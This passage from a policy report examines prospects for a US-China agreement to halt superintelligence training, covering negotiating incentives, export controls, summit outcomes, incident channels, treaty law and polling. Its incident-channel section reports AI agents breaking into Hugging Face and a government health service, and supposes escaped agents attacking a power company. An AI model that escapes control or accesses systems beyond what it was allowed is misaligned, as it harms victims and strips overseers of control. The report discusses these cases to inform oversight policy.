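The military argument also gives China a reason to sign. Qi warns that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, so the weaker side might feel it had to use its weapons before it lost them. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so an American superintelligence could threaten its deterrent sooner than a Chinese one could threaten America's. CNAS cautions that AGI would not automatically make either country more powerful, since each would still have to apply it to useful tasks at a reasonable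 cost. If both governments believed that, each would see less to gain from cheating and less to fear from coming second.

### Can Washington keep its word?

Chinese negotiators could cite the Iran nuclear deal as evidence that the United States might abandon an agreement even if the other side complies. The United States left that deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran had kept within its limits. The INF Treaty is a weaker example, because Russia had broken it before the United States withdrew. But American officials also wanted to match China's missiles, which the treaty had never covered, so Beijing may see the withdrawal as more than a response to Russia's violation.

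American chip policy has changed repeatedly. Within a year, the US went from banning sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China to licensing sales of the much more powerful H200. On 16 November 2026 it announced curbs on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

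The Straits Times reports that Trump opened that meeting by reassuring Xi that they were "never going to have a problem" while both men were in charge. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and MIRI expects a halt to last for decades.

Americans have similar doubts about China. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal commercial secrets, and by 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement.

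An agreement can account for the risk of bad faith if each side gives up only a little at a time and can see the other doing the same. A halt on training suits this approach better than the Iran deal did in one respect, because it is easier to reverse. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and could not get it back when the United States withdrew. A country that has only stopped training still has its chips and can start again if its rival does. It would have lost research time, but so would the rival, unless the rival had cheated. Being able to restart makes a halt easier to accept, but it also lets either country break the agreement quickly.

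### Russia and the countries that host computing

In 2017 President Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Russia has little prospect of leading because it lacks advanced chips and, like China, is subject to American export controls. In July 2026 it was among 29 countries that signed up as founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). This suggests that Russia prefers a forum that the United States doesn't run, but it is weak evidence of whether Russia would accept limits on its own AI training.

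A country with almost no chance of winning the race, like Russia, has the most to gain from a halt. In the illustration above, a race between the others is worth −12 to it. But it would benefit from a halt whether or not it signed, so Russia could withhold its signature and ask for something in return, such as relief from sanctions. MIRI's earlier draft gave Russia a permanent seat, but the latest draft would give it no vote, which gives it less reason to sign. Russia's nuclear arsenal would also make other countries hesitate to bomb its data centres, though without many chips it would have fewer ways to exploit that protection.

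The Gulf states have used their money and cheap energy to enter the AI industry by hosting computing power. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At the earlier figure of about one kilowatt per H100, the campus could run about five million H100s, more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China at the end of 2025. Newer chips would do more computation with the same electricity.

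Countries that host AI chips can profit from a race to superintelligence without building it themselves, by renting the chips to those who do. If most countries accepted inspectors, the few that still offered unmonitored chips could charge a great deal for them. A host would keep all of the rent while facing the same risk from superintelligence as every other country.

Still, hosts are easier to deter than superpowers. They depend on imported chips, and many also depend on American protection. G42, the main Emirati AI company, agreed to phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. MIRI's draft would also let monitored data centres keep serving existing models to customers worldwide, so hosts would lose mainly the income from large training runs.

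Some hosts are keeping their options open. Indonesia was a founding member of China's new organisation, and BIS tightened chip licensing for it and other countries in November 2026. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars over five years. China can also offer free open models, but it has few advanced chips to spare. For now, a host that wants a very large data centre needs Nvidia, so an agreement that controlled Nvidia's sales would strongly constrain it. That constraint will weaken if Huawei one day has chips to export.

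### Leverage or distrust

Supporters of chip controls can argue that they give Washington leverage, because if Beijing wants Nvidia's best chips, Washington could offer them in return for limits and inspections. Critics can answer that the controls convince Beijing that every American safety proposal is a trick to hold China back. Chinese officials can also read reports like the one Axios published in January 2025, cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, that the Biden White House calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

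In September 2026, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told KPBS that if Washington wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to chips, Beijing will ask "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

Chips alone may do little to persuade China to join an agreement. Brookings notes that after Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. Fortune (2026) reports that American controls have spurred China to develop its own technology, which would make American chips less valuable as a concession each year. China would probably value chipmaking machines more, since it buys many of the ones it can still get. But the machines would also let it make chips after leaving an agreement, so Washington should be least willing to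 trade them. Chips delivered to a monitored data centre would be a safer offer.

Export controls also give the United States leverage only if it is willing to lift them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that America and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Anyone who wants controls for that reason will not want to lift them in exchange for China signing an agreement. If Congress permanently bans sales of Blackwell chips to China, a president who wanted to make that deal might first need Congress to pass another law.

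In the race model, widening a lead can backfire if it also raises enmity. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 with enmity at 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.6. If chip controls widened the lead to 0.4 but raised enmity to 0.8, safety would fall to 0.5. If enmity rose only to 0.6, safety would increase to 0.67. The two sides of the argument disagree about whether controls would raise enmity proportionally more than they widen the lead, and the formula can't settle this because nobody has measured enmity between Washington and Beijing on this scale.

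Even if export controls destroy trust, they have not prevented talks. China agreed to an AI dialogue in 2026 while the controls were in force. In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, three days after Washington announced the November curbs, Beijing called for more coordination on AI risks and did not mention chips, The Straits Times reports. There is even less evidence so far that controls give leverage than that they destroy trust, because China has not accepted any limit on training in exchange for chips. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

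Washington could partly meet the demand Yuyuantantian made in August, which does not involve chips, by passing a federal law that requires outside audits of American AI companies. It would need such a law to carry out an agreement anyway.

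## US-China talks so far and the legal form of a deal

By 4 December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. They had announced no limits on the size or capability of the models either country could train. The only evidence for some of the newest understandings is what one side said afterwards.

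| Date | Outcome | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | A common text that both governments endorsed |
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Separate accounts, no joint statement |
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's account of the Lima meeting |
| May 2026 | Plan for a new AI dialogue | A Chinese announcement and press reports |
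| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Each government's list of outcomes |
| 19 November 2026 | Call for coordination against AI safety risks | The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting |
| 20 November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters |
| 20 November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | A television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

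### From Bletchley to Lima

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union acknowledged there that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together but left each country to choose its own rules.

Later that month President Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to official talks, which took place in Geneva the following May. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, while China saw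 the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier climate talks. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little change from either country, since neither had announced a plan to give AI that decision, and both could still use AI to detect an attack or advise the person deciding. Even so, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the latest round of summits ended, describes it as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in 2025, as did the State Department post whose holder had helped lead the American delegation.

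### The September texts

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to resume AI talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Officials held the first session under Trump that September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes it as part of a round of trade consultations. Bessent focused on setting up an incident channel, Berkowitz reports.

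The White House published its list of summit outcomes on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. The lists nearly match in substance, since both governments promise the dialogue and the incident channel. The next exchange is due by November in the American list and in November in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Chinese list also includes an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

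The US and Chinese governments disagreed about terminology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence". China called its version the "AI Dialogue", and its foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A month later, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (quoted in Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). A worldwide ban on superintelligence would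 need the kind of global governance that Kratsios rejected. He left more room for a deal between the US and China alone, but it would not bind other countries.

Bessent set out a fuller American agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange could help a later agreement more than the incident channel, because governments that want to limit a dangerous ability must first agree on how to measure it. China's public summary did not mention testing.

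### Shenzhen and after

When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that the two leaders agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole.

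Trump announced his "joint guardrails" in Washington the next day. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulation. Yet VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He may mean that he would accept rules made with Xi but not at the United Nations.

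In a CNBC interview, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These are two different rules. The first would cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles. The second would not, because it would apply only to major operations, and someone would have to decide which operations count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

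VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military understanding. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The governments have not published a definition of human involvement, a way of checking it or any text of the guardrails.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as that round. By early December, neither appears to have announced a separate session.

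Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects that meeting to settle cuts in import duties and the future of the tariff truce. The truce had been due to expire on 10 November, and the two governments extended it by only two months. The guardrails have no such deadline. Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI in Miami would probably come from the two presidents rather than from the group.

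### How an incident channel would work

A warning would start with company staff noticing that a model had done something dangerous and telling their own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. American reporting rules are patchy. A 2025 California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but the state has no duty to tell Beijing. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, but those rules were not written for runaway AI.

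Officials would then decide whether the incident was serious enough to pass on. Triolo suggests passing on incidents in which an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, because it did little damage. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but makes companies and governments reveal more about their failures.

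Triolo proposes dedicated technical staff to receive alerts, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. EconoTimes reported that, as of mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert.

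If an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take this for an attack ordered by Washington and retaliate. An American official could use the channel to explain that the agents had escaped, list the computers they were using and say when the company expected to shut them down. China could check some of this against its own records, but would have to decide whether to believe the rest, since a government could disguise a deliberate attack as an accident. Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria a technical failure could be misread as an attack.

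A channel can carry a useful warning only after the company discovers the problem. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, so a channel would not have helped during that week. A channel between two countries also would not necessarily help a third. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service, and Australia would not be part of this arrangement.

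Cold War precedents show that such a system is possible. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The agreement made clear when each side had to contact the other. Without such a duty, calls may go unanswered, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

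An incident channel could reduce the danger of war and give both governments some shared evidence about how models fail. But it would not prevent companies from training stronger models, even after an incident.

### The United Nations

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, 2026). The UN also created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and effects. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Neither the Dialogue nor the panel can impose rules on governments.

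The UN Security Council can impose legal obligations on every country. In 2004 it ordered all countries to pass laws against helping terrorists obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit for AI training, they could try to extend it to other countries in the same way, though Russia, Britain or France could veto it. The United States would have to change its policy to take this route.

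### Four legal forms

The United States could enter an agreement against superintelligence in any of four ways.

| Form | Who must approve it in the United States | Binding under international law? | How a later president could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | Yes | In practice alone, after giving the required notice |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority of both houses | Yes | Usually alone, but the statute would remain |
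| Executive agreement | The president | Yes | Alone, after any required notice |
| Political commitment | Nobody besides the officials who make it | No | At any time |

China would have the same legal claim against the United States under any of the first three. The three differ in how much domestic support they need and in what the president can carry out afterwards.

President Nixon sought approval for the two SALT I agreements of 1972 in different ways. The Senate approved the limits on missile defences as a treaty, by 88 votes to 2. Both houses approved the temporary limits on missile launchers by joint resolution. Nixon could not have made the launcher deal on his own authority, because a 1961 law forbids a president to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or legislation. A future president who wanted to cap AI training without Congress's approval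 would face an argument about whether a general-purpose model is an armament.

An executive agreement is better suited to what Bessent described. The president commands the armed forces, so he could order them to keep a human involved in launching major operations without an act of Congress. He could also open government laboratories to inspection, but he has much less power over a private company's data centre. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. A president who ordered companies to hand over their chips would risk the same result.

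Political commitments are the quickest to make. The Bletchley Declaration and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran were both political commitments. They can work while both governments want them to, but a country that breaks one has not broken international law. A 2022 amendment to US law requires the State Department to report important non-binding instruments to Congress, as it does binding agreements. It is doubtful that this requirement covers unwritten understandings.

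### The law that companies would have to obey

Even a treaty might not restrain OpenAI or Anthropic unless Congress also passed a law. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties bind the United States internationally but are not enforceable in American courts, and that the president cannot turn them into domestic law on his own. Criminal penalties require an act of Congress whatever the type of treaty. The United States joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, but Congress did not make it a crime for private citizens to develop biological weapons until about fifteen years later. AI companies release new models every few months, so a law that took that long would come too late to restrain them.

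A US law implementing a training limit would have to name the regulator, require developers to report large runs, and set penalties large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It would also have to let inspectors into private buildings. Congress might follow the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors enter an American plant with the owner's consent or a warrant. But that act also lets the president refuse any inspection he thinks may threaten national security. If Congress copied that clause for AI, Beijing would probably demand the same right, and each government could keep inspectors out of the data centres that worried the other most.

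Existing law is of little help because export controls do not cover training inside the United States. Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How easily a later president could leave

Presidents have repeatedly left treaties without asking the Senate. George W. Bush left the missile-defence treaty in 2002, and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. When senators sued to stop President Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1979, the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who has the power to withdraw. Agreements that rest on the president alone are even less stable. The United States has joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice.

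Congress can try to make withdrawal harder. A law passed in 2023 bars the president from withdrawing the US from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested it in court, but negotiators could ask for a similar clause.

If Congress wrote a limit on AI training into law, American companies would still have to obey it after a president left the international agreement behind it, unless the act tied the limit to the agreement. But the president could decline to enforce the law, as Trump did in 2025 when he told the Justice Department not to enforce a ban on TikTok under Chinese ownership. Congress had passed that ban with large majorities, and the Supreme Court had upheld it. Congress could reduce the risk of non-enforcement by letting states or private citizens sue violators.

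### The votes from January 2027

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold the Senate 56 to 44 and have won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173. The calculations below assume that every member votes and that all Democrats vote the same way.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to a treaty | 67 in the Senate | 11 |
| Ending a filibuster on ordinary legislation | 60 in the Senate | 4 |
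| Passing a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| Overriding a veto | 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House | 11 senators and up to 31 representatives |

A treaty therefore needs seven more Republican senators than an agreement approved by both houses, and 34 Republicans could block it. Eleven Republican votes is a high number, but thirteen Republicans voted for the New START nuclear treaty with Russia in 2010, when the Senate approved it by 71 to 26.

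Trump will be president until January 2029, and he matters more than the exact Senate count. The Senate cannot vote on a treaty unless he negotiates and submits it. Congress could pass a domestic cap against his wishes, but overriding his veto would take as many senators as approving a treaty. If he negotiated an agreement with Xi, many Republicans might follow him, and a treaty would need 23 Democrats if all 44 Republicans voted yes. An agreement made by Trump may therefore have a better chance in this Senate than one that Democrats try to force on him.

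Few members of Congress have endorsed a ban. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that humanity could keep control of a far smarter system. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, responded with a statement rather than a bill. She reposted the essay and called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", VOA reports.

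Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It addresses superintelligence more directly than most bills. It would make developers submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for evaluation before deploying them. The department would also give Congress options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to nationalisation. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

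More members favour oversight of companies. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. Such a law would give the government some of the information needed for both an incident channel and a training limit, though it would not stop recursive self-improvement.

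### What the polls asked

The Future of Life Institute's poll of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 produced the results most favourable to a ban. Its 64 percent figure combines people who thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable with people who thought it should never be developed. Another 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. Somebody who wants fairly light regulation would fit well in neither the 64 percent nor the 5 percent.

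Other polls found majority support for less demanding measures. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. When YouGov polled voters in 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 72 percent preferred to slow AI down and 8 percent to speed it up.

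None of these questions tested whether respondents would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or an agreement that gave up an American lead. Support might fall once opponents raised those points. According to Lau and colleagues, an NBC exit poll in November 2026 found that AI and data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. This suggests that politicians can win or lose votes on AI, but a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use does not necessarily want a treaty with China.
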